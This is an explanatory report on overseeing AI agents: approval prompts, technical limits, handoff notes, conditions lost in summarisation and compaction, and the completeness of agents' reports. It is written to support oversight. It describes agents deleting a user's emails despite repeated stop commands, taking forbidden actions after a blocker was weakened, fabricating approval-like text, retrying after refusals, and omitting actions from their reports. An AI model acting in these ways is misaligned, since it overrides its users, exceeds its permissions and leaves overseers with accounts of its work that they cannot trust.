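Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the fourth interface reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People decided about five seconds faster with the fourth interface. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

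Even with the best interface, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also refused more of the legitimate ones, which matters a lot outside the laboratory, where nearly all requests are legitimate. If the same rates held for 1,000 requests, ten of them unsafe, people using the fourth interface would refuse about three more unsafe requests and about 58 more legitimate ones than people using the short description. That trade makes sense for payments and mass emails, but makes little sense for every file the agent opens. In practice the rates would probably be worse, because people who almost never see an unsafe request stop looking for one.

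The researchers also tested the software behind the fourth interface as an automatic block, with no person involved. It records which files the agent made from which others and compares that record with the user's instruction. In 120 runs with planted attacks, unauthorised actions fell from 52 to 6 with one small model and from 58 to 7 with another. The agent completed only four fewer legitimate jobs with each model. But the block needs a full record of what the agent did, and it stopped many more legitimate jobs when parts of the record were missing.

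### Choosing between a prompt and a technical limit

Each extra approval request takes attention from the others, so a person should see only those that need their judgement. In the Magentic-UI study, participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but half of the 12 thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review, because people can inspect and reverse the edits later.

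A technical limit is better than an approval prompt when the answer is always no, or when the person being asked has no authority to say yes. It also works however tired that person is. But limits need maintenance. Anthropic notes that a sealed-off environment needs new settings for each new task the agent has to do. Limits also can't settle what a request means. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user intended. A mailing tool can block certain addresses, but that doesn't ensure the agent sends the table the manager had in mind.

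| Action in the renewal job | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read both tables | None | It changes nothing |
| Draft the emails | None | The agent can easily redo them |
| Change the customer database | The agent gets no permission to write to it | The job doesn't require it |
| Email someone on the do-not-contact list | The mailing tool refuses the address | The answer is always no |
| Send before legal approval | The mailing tool holds the emails until the legal team records its approval | The manager can't give this approval |
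| Send the approved offer | One prompt to the manager | It is irreversible, and only the manager knows who should get it |

A short delay can also help. If the mailing tool waits an hour before it sends anything, the manager has time to cancel, which PocketOS did not have.

### Two prompts for the same email

Suppose the company has set these limits, the legal team has approved the text, and the agent has taken its list from the customer database. A poor prompt would read: "Run send_campaign with recipients_final.csv? Approve / Deny." The manager can't tell who will get the email or how many people will, and has probably already approved a dozen similar prompts that day.

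A good prompt for the same action would contain these lines:

| Line in the prompt | What the manager can check |
|---|---|
| "Send the renewal offer to 4,050 people now?" | Whether the number is plausible. The manager expected about 3,450. |
| "You asked: 'Email our lapsed subscribers the renewal offer.'" | Whether the action matches the request |
| "The list contains everyone marked as lapsed in the customer database, except 150 people on the do-not-contact list." | Whether the agent used the right source |
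| "In the billing table, 600 of these people have not lapsed." | What the earlier choice of table has led to |
| "The text is the version that legal approved on Tuesday." | Whether anybody has changed it since |
| "You cannot recall the emails afterwards." | How carefully to read the rest |

The buttons should offer more than yes and no. Four of the Magentic-UI participants asked for a third option, and the useful one here is "Send only to the 3,450 who have lapsed in billing." *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a review screen where the user can also rewrite individual paragraphs of an email before approving it. The screen has been demonstrated but not tested against a plain prompt. A refusal should come with a reason, because agents often try another route after a person refuses. If the manager clicks "Don't send" without mentioning billing, the agent may propose emailing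 the same 4,050 people with a different subject line.

The harness should take the number, the source and the text from its own record of the agent's steps, not from the agent's description of them. An agent that never compared the two tables can't supply the line about the 600 people, but the manager would still see "customer database" and a number that is 600 too high. If the list or the text changes after the manager approves, the harness should request approval again.

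A team can test its approval prompts by turning off sending, putting the wrong recipient list in a routine mailing, and seeing whether the approver notices.

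## Handing over unfinished work to another agent or a person

In the renewal job, an agent may finish the recipient list but have to stop because the legal team is still reviewing the offer text. By the time the team approves it, the agent's session may have ended, or the manager may have passed the job to a colleague or a different model. The agent that stopped is the predecessor, and whoever continues is the successor.

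Some harnesses deliberately end a session and continue the work in a new one. Anthropic noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long programming jobs too early as its context window filled. Condensing the earlier conversation wasn't enough to fix this, but starting a new session with a structured handoff note was. A newer model, Opus 4.5, mostly stopped doing this, so the engineer who ran the harness removed the restarts. Better models may need fewer planned handoffs, but some work, such as a legal review, can still take longer than one session.

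### What a successor has to find out again

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured how much work a successor repeats when it doesn't know what its predecessor did. A coding agent running the model Qwen started on 75 real software problems. The researchers interrupted it after its first change to the program, after the first test result that followed, and, in the 31 runs that got that far, after its first change in response to a failed test. This produced 181 unfinished jobs.

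They froze the files at each point and had three models continue from there under four conditions. In every condition, the successor received the original task and the files as the predecessor had left them. It also received either nothing more, the predecessor's full trace, a prose summary, or a note with fixed headings such as changed files, latest test result, remaining uncertainty and recommended next action. A model wrote the summaries and parts of the notes from the trace after the interruption, so the method also works when an agent stops without warning.

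The table gives the results for the successors Qwen, Gemma and Devstral, in that order. An event is one action by the model or one result from a tool.

| What the successor received besides the task and files | Median events | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99, 49, 175 | 46.4%, 42.5%, 34.3% |
| Full trace | 41, 21, 73 | 52.5%, 49.2%, 49.2% |
| Prose summary | 53, 33, 123 | 51.4%, 44.2%, 43.6% |
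| Note with fixed headings | 55, 39, 125 | 50.8%, 43.6%, 44.8% |

The trace cut the number of events by 57% to 59%, and the summaries and notes cut it by 20% to 46%. Successors that had only the files spent the extra events inspecting changes, rerunning tests and working out what the predecessor had already tried. The opening prompt was about nine times as long with the trace as with a note (a median of 87,000 characters against 10,000), but the trace still reduced total tokens because the successor explored less. These figures leave out the tokens used to write the notes, which are probably few compared with the hundreds of thousands saved.

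### Why success improved less than effort

A model that takes over a programming job can recover most of the missing information by reading the changed code and running the tests again. A note saves it that work but doesn't make it a better programmer.

The 181 jobs also left limited room for improvement. In 61, the predecessor had already solved the problem when the researchers interrupted it, and successors with only the files preserved 77% to 95% of those solutions. In the 110 that still needed completing, successors with only the files solved 14% to 24%, and those given the most helpful format solved 24% to 28%. Most of the remaining problems were probably too hard for these fairly small models, regardless of what they knew about the earlier attempt.

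The full trace raised success rates by a statistically clear margin for all three models, but the summaries and notes did so only for Devstral. Information about the earlier work helped most when the job was handed over after a failed test. Devstral solved 19.4% of those jobs with only the files and 38.7% with either the trace or the prose summary. The files show what the predecessor changed, but not which test had failed or what the change was meant to fix.

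A missing note may do more harm in office work than in programming. A successor in the renewal job can recount the names on the list, but can't recover something the manager said on the phone by searching the mailing folder. Without a note of the call, the successor could get the result wrong as well as waste effort. KC and Budathoki tested only programming, so the small gains in success they found don't show that notes matter little in other work.

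### When the predecessor's history gets in the way

Giving a successor more history doesn't always help. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a user switches between a cheap model and a stronger one partway through a programming problem. The experiments paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol, and tested switches in both directions at seven points. The successor always received the original task and the changed files, but how much of the predecessor's history it received varied.

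| Share of problems solved | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Switch with full history | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Switch with predecessor's summary | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Switch with no history | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 85.8% |

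The figures for one model alone differ between columns because each column covers only the problems still unfinished at the switch. Removing the history raised success by about 3 points for the Claude pair and 12 for the GPT pair when the stronger model took over, but lowered it by about 5 points in both pairs when the weaker model did. The results in *Handoff Debt* fit this pattern, since Devstral did worst with only the files and gained most from the trace.

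Ganz and colleagues suggest that a strong model may get stuck on a weaker model's mistakes, whereas a weaker model can use reasoning that it couldn't have produced itself. They did not test this explanation directly. When they told Opus that a different model had written the history, its success rate rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%. Warning a model about a bad history is therefore a poor substitute for leaving parts of it out.

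Sometimes it is better to start again. Switching from Haiku to Opus with the full history cost $1.61 per problem. Restarting with Opus on the original task cost $0.90, including Haiku's discarded work, and solved ten percentage points more of the problems. With the GPT pair, restarting also solved more problems but cost more than continuing ($0.51 against $0.36). Restarting is this simple only if the first agent's work had no effects outside its own files. If the first agent has already emailed half the subscribers, for example, a successor that starts again will send those people a second email.

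The programming problems also came with a complete description at the start, so a successor without the history still had every requirement. In another experiment, users revealed their requirements over several messages. With the full conversation, Opus closed 86% of the gap between Haiku's score and its own, compared with 47% in the programming test. The researchers didn't try removing the history in that experiment, but doing so would have removed many of the users' requirements.

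A task's history contains what the user asked for and what the predecessor thought and tried. The successor always needs the user's instructions, preferably word for word. How much of the predecessor's reasoning to include depends on who takes over. A much stronger model may do better with only the instructions, the work so far and a few plain facts, while a weaker model should get the predecessor's reasoning too.

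### Fixed headings or prose

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared formats of the same length on 739 invented tasks. In one task, an agent has already changed the delivery address on an order and the successor only has to report on it. The successor passed a task only if it met every requirement. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks passed |
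|---|---|
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| The most recent part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured note (facts, commitments, actions taken, remaining work) | 52.1% |
| Full transcript | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, taken from the answer key | 85.3% |

The last row is informative even though nobody has an answer key in real work. The full transcript contained everything that had happened, but GPT-5.4 often failed to work out from it where the task stood. If the predecessor states this directly and correctly, its successor doesn't have to work it out.

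All six models in the study passed more tasks with structured notes than with the recent transcript. But when the researchers also checked whether the successor had recorded the order's status correctly, five of the six did worse with structured notes, although only one of those declines was statistically clear. KC and Budathoki also found that neither headings nor prose worked consistently better. In one of their cases, a structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor given that note failed a problem that successors given the prose summary or the trace solved. Headings remind the writer to cover each topic, but a vague entry under the right heading can still mislead the reader.

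Successors may also ignore a clear entry. Li, Maeda and colleagues examined 114 runs in which a structured note recorded that the address change was complete, and in two of them the successor made the change again. Repeating an address change does no harm, but 3,450 people would notice a second renewal offer. The mailing tool should therefore block duplicate offers to the same person, whatever the note contains.

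### What hospitals learned about handovers

Hospitals face this problem at every change of shift, when one doctor passes responsibility for a ward to another. Many now use a procedure called I-PASS, whose name stands for its five elements. The table shows what each could look like in the renewal job.

| Element | In a hospital | In the renewal job |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Nobody can recall the emails once they have gone out |
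| Patient summary | What has happened so far and the current plan | The list is ready and the agent has sent nothing |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | Draft the email |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might change, and what to do then | If the legal team changes the offer, show the manager the new text |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor summarises the case aloud | The successor restates the job before acting |

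The main evidence comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2014). Researchers counted errors across 10,740 patient admissions at nine hospitals, for six months before the hospitals introduced I-PASS and six months afterwards. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and injuries caused by errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods.

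This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the fall. Unpreventable injuries stayed about the same, so a general change in the patients or in how injuries were counted is less likely. Only six of the nine hospitals improved significantly. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the study can't show how much any one element of I-PASS contributed.

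The receiver's summary probably still matters because, unlike a question, it can reveal misunderstandings that the receiver is unaware of, and the other doctor can correct them on the spot. It provides the evidence of understanding that Clark and Brennan consider necessary for common ground. Doctors rarely summarise unprompted. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, all the doctors asked questions when they received a handover, but only one summarised what they had heard, and only for one patient. When the doctors gave handovers, they left out almost half of the information that experts considered essential.

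The first four elements can easily become headings in an agent's note. The fifth needs some care because a language model can paraphrase a note fluently and still act against it. In the tasks about orders, structured notes raised the share of successors that correctly reported completed work from 77.3% to 87.3%, but made no real difference to the share that stayed within the limit on address changes (95.3%, compared with 95.5%). None of these experiments tested whether agents work better if they restate the job first.

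If a team tries this, the summary has to go to somebody who would notice a mistake, such as the manager or the predecessor's session if it is still open. It also helps to ask the successor what it would do in a particular situation, since it can't answer that by rewording the note.

### When a person takes over

Customer-service systems often pass work from an AI agent to a person. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, looked at the documentation of three of them. Microsoft Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history and relevant variables. Intercom's agent, Fin, can pass on an AI-generated summary of the conversation. Salesforce Agentforce keeps the complete history in an email thread, where the employee replies.

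All three save customers from repeating themselves, but Zhu and colleagues point out that none of the documentation describes a test of whether the employee has understood the case. They argue that delivering the records doesn't show that the receiver can use them. Under their proposal, the receiving team must explain what the job covers, apply the relevant knowledge, identify open questions and know whom to consult before others rely on the handover. They haven't tested the proposal, and they accept that a check should be in proportion to the responsibility. Checking would take longer than dealing with a lost password, but two questions are worth asking before a mailing to thousands of customers.

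Proposals for what the agent should pass on agree on most points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends passing on the original goal word for word, what the agent achieved and what failed, the reason it stopped, the saved state of the work, and suggested next steps, clearly labeled as suggestions. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) adds the full conversation and a readable account of what the agent was trying to do. The full conversation should be an attachment because it can be long. The typical prompt with a trace in *Handoff Debt* has 87,000 characters, which would take a person about an hour to read.

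People who take over from a machine may also have stopped paying close attention while it worked, a problem that a new agent session doesn't have. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews research on pilots, drivers and other operators who monitor automated systems. These operators tend to become complacent and less vigilant, and they may struggle to understand the system or take back control when it does something unexpected. A manager who delegated the mailing three hours ago and has been in meetings since is probably in a similar position, though with minutes to catch up rather than the seconds a driver has.

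An agent shouldn't expect this person to remember where the job stood. Its message should open with the decision the agent needs and what will happen if nobody answers, for example: "I need to know whether legal has approved the offer text. Until then I will send nothing." The message should also make clear who now has the job. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for teams of people and agents, requires the receiver to accept tasks before they change hands at the end of a shift. Acceptance doesn't prove that the receiver understands the job, but it prevents a mailing from sitting untouched because two people each think the other has it.

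### A handoff note for the renewal job

Suppose the agent received the six-line brief, built the list on Tuesday afternoon and then stopped. The note below has six parts, and the last column shows how the successor can check each entry. *Handoff Debt* likewise instructed successors to treat a note as evidence to verify.

| Part | Entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| State | "The recipient list is finished. It has 3,450 people and is in renewal_recipients.csv. I have not drafted or sent any emails, and I have not changed either table." | Count the rows and look in the sent folder |
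| Decisions, with reasons | "I used the billing table because the manager told me that the customer database is wrong for hundreds of people. I removed 150 people because they are on the do-not-contact list." | Compare with the original brief |
| Assumptions | "Forty people have two email addresses. I used the one in billing. Nobody has confirmed this." | Ask the manager |
| Failed attempts | "I first matched the do-not-contact list by name and missed 19 people because of spelling differences. Match by customer number." | Compare the two methods if you rebuild the list |
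| Open conditions | "Send nothing until the legal team has approved the offer text in writing. They had not done so by 4 p.m. on Tuesday." | Find the written approval and make sure it covers the current text |
| Next step (suggestion) | "Draft the email. Rebuild the list just before sending, because some people may have renewed since Tuesday." | Compare with the original brief |

The note includes reasons so that a successor doesn't mistakenly undo the agent's decisions. If it gave only the number 3,450, a successor that found 4,200 lapsed subscribers in the customer database might conclude that the list was incomplete and add the rest. The note mentions the failed attempt because matching by name is the obvious method, and the successor would probably try it too. It states the open condition, not just the status of the text, so that the successor knows to wait.

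The harness should attach the full original brief and, as with approval prompts, fill in as much as it can from its own records, including the number of emails sent. An agent that wrongly concludes it has sent none then can't pass that error on. KC and Budathoki similarly had software fill in facts such as the changed files and the latest test command, and had a model write the parts that needed interpretation, such as the remaining uncertainty.

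The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests testing a handoff note by starting a new session with the note but without the old conversation, then seeing whether the agent can name the completed work, the open issues and the next thing to check. Anything you have to explain to the agent is missing from the note.

A manager can add one question that the agent can't answer by repeating the text: "The legal team has just approved the offer. What do you do now?" An agent that has understood the note will draft the email and rebuild the list before sending anything. If it proposes to email the 3,450 people already in the file, it has overlooked anyone who renewed after Tuesday.

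## Keeping prohibitions and conditions in force when instructions are summarised

The handoff note for the renewal job includes an instruction to send nothing until the legal team has approved the offer text. If the successor passes the job on and shortens this to "Legal approval is still pending", the prohibition is lost. This is harder to notice than if the successor had left the line out, because a manager who skims the note for the word "legal" will still find it.

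### How a requirement turns into a remark

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this loss with invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or sharing a document outside the company. Each task had a blocker, such as a missing approval. Language models played three roles. A reviewer read the full record and identified the blocker, and a handoff writer turned the review into a note. An executor then read the note and the goal, but not the company's policy, and chose from a fixed list of actions.

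In one task, the reviewer flags that the security team has not approved sharing a summary with outsiders. The writer mentions the approval but calls it "a formality" that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledges that approval is missing and tries to send the summary anyway.

Sun and colleagues described every blocker with four fields: its stop status (that the action is forbidden for now), the unmet condition, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. They counted a blocker as weakened if the note turned it into a caveat, put it off, or left out information needed to act on it. The reviewer correctly identified the blocker in all 1,296 episodes of the main experiment, which were run on six model configurations, so every failure happened later. The table shows the main results.

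| What the writer did with the blocker | Blockers weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out (ownership deferral) | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it over several steps (multi-step compression) | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
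| Cited a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Summarised it in a format meant to preserve it | 27.8% | 0% |

In the renewal job, ownership deferral might produce the line "Whoever sends the emails should make sure legal is happy." No one is assigned to get legal's approval, so the next agent may conclude that it can decide the matter itself.

The experiment steered the writer towards each kind of wording, for example by putting a deadline ahead of the blocker. The percentages therefore apply to notes written under that steering and do not measure how often ordinary notes weaken a blocker. One model also simulated the "several steps" of compression in a single response. Results varied widely between models. Averaged over all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% of blockers and never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning switched on weakened 64.8% and took forbidden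 actions in 58.3% of episodes.

### Why a weakened note did not always lead to a forbidden action

Multi-step compression damaged more notes than ownership deferral did, but the executor working from the notes took about half as many forbidden actions after compression as after deferral.

A note that loses or weakens a prohibition can still keep the executor from violating it if the note retains the permitted fallback. The multi-step summaries lost the stop status in 86.1% of cases, but the fallback in only 54.2%. An executor that reads "request approval from security" has something safe to do, even if the note doesn't make clear that sending is forbidden. Notes written for restarting a job fit this explanation well. Half weakened the blocker, but none lost the fallback, and only 1.4% led to a forbidden action. Ownership deferral probably did more harm because its wording also suggests that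 the executor has the authority to go ahead. Sun and colleagues did not test either explanation separately.

A team that checks only its agents' final actions will miss some of the blockers that summarising has weakened. In a smaller comparison of summaries, light summarising weakened a quarter of the blockers but caused no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff weakened all of them, and 54.2% of those episodes ended in a forbidden action.

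### Repairing the note or warning its reader

Sun and colleagues then tested two remedies on 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged. One was to restore the missing fields. The other was to leave the note alone and tell the executor to check whether it had authorisation. Each row below covers 128 runs.

| Remedy | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
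| Restore all four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
| Restore all except the stop label | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Restore all except one of the other three | 90.6% to 92.2% | 0% |
| Leave the note alone, but have the executor check authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |

The authorisation check worked almost as well as the full repair, but it left 95.3% of the notes damaged, which matters when somebody else uses the same note. An agent told to check for approval may find none and wait. If a colleague picks up the job the next day and gives the note to an agent without that instruction, the emails may go out without approval.

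The stop label, a plain statement that the blocker is still in force, accounted for most of the reduction in forbidden actions. In another experiment with freshly written notes, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 81.2% to zero when the researchers restored only the label. When they restored only the unmet condition, the rate fell only to 73.4%, so most executors went ahead even though they could read that approval was missing.

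The executor's instructions largely explain this. Sun and colleagues told it to trust the note, to use the fallback if the note contained an explicit blocker, and not to stop for caveats. Under those rules, "legal has not approved the text" is a caveat and "do not send" is a blocker. A more cautious executor might have stopped on reading that approval was missing, so the experiment probably exaggerates the label's importance. The tasks were also synthetic, with fixed permissions, and the executor could not look up the approval or phone the legal team. Still, a successor often has little besides the note, and a writer can't know how cautious the next reader will be, so it is worth adding "do not send".

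### Context compaction

A condition can weaken or disappear even if the same agent does the whole job. When a long session has nearly filled the context window, most harnesses have the model summarise the work so far, then replace the older conversation with the summary. This process, called context compaction, is in effect a handoff from the agent to itself, and the user may not notice it.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that the timing of compaction (replacing earlier conversation with a summary) made little difference to the scores of two models with large context windows. An agent can usually recover what it needs by rereading its own files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. In one programming test, the opening message contained three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On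 average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, even though the harness explicitly prompted the model to keep constraints. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. The researchers suspect that a model summarises what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a prohibition. In the renewal job, a summary would very likely keep "draft the offer email" but might well lose "send nothing yet".

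Estimates of the overall loss vary widely. Summaries kept 81% of the constraints in those real sessions, but only 17% in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models, and they inserted rules into long, often unrelated conversations, which probably makes the rules easier to drop. In tests by Salle and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.5, so a company can't assume that a figure for one model applies to another.

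Agents are more likely to break a rule when a summary leaves it out. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later asked for something that would break it. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After the earlier context was compacted into a summary, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. In a check on five of the models, they broke the rule in 38% of the cases where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary had kept it.

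Compaction increased violations most for company rules such as a spending limit, where they rose by 50 percentage points. They rose by only 6 points for general safety norms such as keeping a customer's social security number private. Training covers many of those norms, but a company's spending limit appears only in the context window. Chen used very short summaries, so the 30% is probably higher than most users would see. In a separate test, violations rose from 7% to 28% when the summary limit shrank from 300 words to 15.

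### The inbox deletion of February 2026

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, says she lost many emails this way. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduces her posts. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and manage email, to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

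The agent started deleting emails in bulk. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down the processes there. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that a speaker at a technology conference said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The posts that Willison quotes give no number.

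The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's explanation is that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the summary lost her instruction to wait. The public accounts don't include the summary, so this remains her diagnosis, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes it to her.

Wang and colleagues showed that the explanation is plausible by re-creating the situation with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and an inbox of 460 emails. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued five times, so the 30% rate is only a rough estimate.

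The loss of the words "don't action" doesn't fully explain the incident. Without them, Yue's request was still only for suggestions, so something else must have turned the job into deleting. The summary may also have caused that change, since in one of the re-created sessions it described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to "be proactive". Yue told another X user, in a reply quoted by Windows Central, that she had deleted all such instructions she could find in the agent's files beforehand, but might have missed something.

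The lost instruction also can't explain why her later messages failed, since she sent them during the deletions. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the plain word "stop". None of her messages was that word alone, but the public accounts don't establish whether that is why they failed.

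The agent could also delete emails without approval, although it needed only read access to suggest deletions. With read-only access, it could not have deleted any emails even after losing the instruction.

### Keeping the condition out of the summary

After the incident, the agent told Yue that it had saved her instruction to its memory as a hard rule. Whether that helps depends on how the harness treats the memory. Chen placed the same rules in different parts of the context and found that compaction caused no extra violations when they were in the system message, whose instructions the harness keeps in full. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the rules were in a user's message, and by 45 when they were in memory entries that had become part of the conversation.

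A standing rule belongs in a file that the harness reloads after every compaction. Claude Code does this with the CLAUDE.md file in a project's main folder. Anthropic warns that rules attached to particular files or subfolders become part of the conversation, which compaction replaces with a summary.

People also state conditions in the middle of a job, when they won't stop to edit a file. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction into a separate list. The harness attached the list to every new summary, so the summariser couldn't shorten it or leave it out. The list kept 90% to 95% of the instructions, depending on the type of conversation. Chen tested the second step, putting the rule back after each compaction, and violations returned to zero. The rule took up about 47 tokens, which is negligible in a long session.

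Such a list also needs a way to remove conditions that no longer apply. If it only grows, the agent may still refuse to send the offer a week after the legal team has approved it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with facts. When earlier facts were reversed, memory systems that only added entries did worse than no memory at all, while systems that revoked outdated entries stayed accurate.

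An agent may break a rule even when the rule is in full view. Right after compaction, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to wait, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, the agent itself wrote something that resembled the user's approval. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. For an irreversible action, the harness should therefore enforce the condition itself, as the mailing tool does when it holds the renewal emails until the legal team records its approval. The written condition is still useful because the agent can learn from it why the tool blocks the action and what to do instead.

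According to its *Compaction* documentation, the OpenClaw harness keeps a copy of the user's current request through repeated compactions, reminds the agent to save important notes before each compaction, and warns the user when a summary fails its quality checks. But routine compaction is silent by default, and the copy of the request has a size limit, so these measures don't guarantee that every condition survives.

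You can test a harness by giving the agent a folder of worthless files and telling it in the chat not to rename any until you say so. You then trigger compaction, which Claude Code and OpenClaw both allow with "/compact", and ask the agent to continue tidying the folder. The test needs several runs because the instruction may be missing from only some of the summaries.

### The legal approval as a four-field record

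Suppose the agent working on the renewal offer writes, "Legal is still looking at the text, but it should be fine, so please check before sending." The message mentions Legal's review, but it weakens or omits each part of the blocker.

| Field | What the sentence gives the next agent | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | A request to check, which the agent could satisfy by rereading the text | "BLOCKED. Do not send the renewal offer to anyone." |
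| Unmet condition | The legal team is looking at the text, and a guess about the outcome | "The legal team has not approved the current offer text in writing." |
| Who can resolve it | Nobody in particular | "Only the legal team. Neither the manager nor an agent can give this approval." |
| Permitted fallback | Nothing | "Draft the emails, update the recipient list, and ask the legal team when it expects to decide." |

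The harness should store this record outside the conversation and attach it unchanged to every summary and handoff note. The agent can shorten everything else, but it should not be able to change the stop status. Otherwise, an agent that misread an email from the lawyers would unlock the mailing for itself and every agent after it.

The legal team lifts the block by recording its approval and which version of the text it read. If the lawyers approve Tuesday's version and someone rewrites the offer on Wednesday, the status should go back to "BLOCKED".

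## What the agent's report includes, omits and overstates

After the renewal emails go out, the agent sends the manager a report, often only a few sentences long. If it begins with "Done", few managers will open the trace.

The agent that does the work also writes the report on it. With older kinds of automation, an engineer decides in advance what a display shows, such as an aircraft's altitude. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that an agent's behaviour and its account of that behaviour come from the same process. However, the harness, not the agent, records each tool call in a trace as it happens, so researchers can compare the report with what the agent did.

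### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich made this comparison with SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. They treated the agent's final message as its report, had a model split it into separate claims, and matched each claim to an action in the trace where they could. Their omission measure is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

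omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim refers to ÷ all actions in the trace)

The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. If each of the four claims matches a different action, omission is 1 − 4/59 = 0.93. Average omission over the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a trace was 0.906, so reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of a session's actions.

The method scores coverage lower than most readers would. Each claim can match only one action, so "I updated all twelve files" counts as mentioning one edit. If a report makes four claims about 59 actions, at least 55 actions count as omitted, so its omission rate can't fall below 0.93.

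In another test, a model read only the report and tried to reconstruct how many actions of each type the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. It scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it was told not to add actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken, whereas a person would assume that an agent opened a file before editing it.

Low coverage isn't a fault in itself, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the trace and nobody would read it. Low coverage also tells the reader little about the quality of the work. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in the others.

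### Which omissions matter

An omission matters if knowing the missing fact would change what the reader does. By that standard, the agent can leave most of its trace out of the report on the renewal job.

| Missing from the report | What the manager would do on learning it |
|---|---|
| The agent opened nine old mailings to copy their layout | Nothing |
| The agent corrected a typing error in a query and ran it again | Nothing |
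| The billing table has 600 fewer lapsed subscribers than the list the agent used | Find out which list is right before using the number |
| The agent also changed entries in the customer database | Decide whether to reverse the changes |
| The agent never looked for a do-not-contact list | Compare the recipients with the list today |

Only about 5% of the claims in the SWE-chat reports were like the last row, about something the agent did not do. A reader can't easily find such a gap in the trace either, because they have to search all of it to establish that an action is missing.

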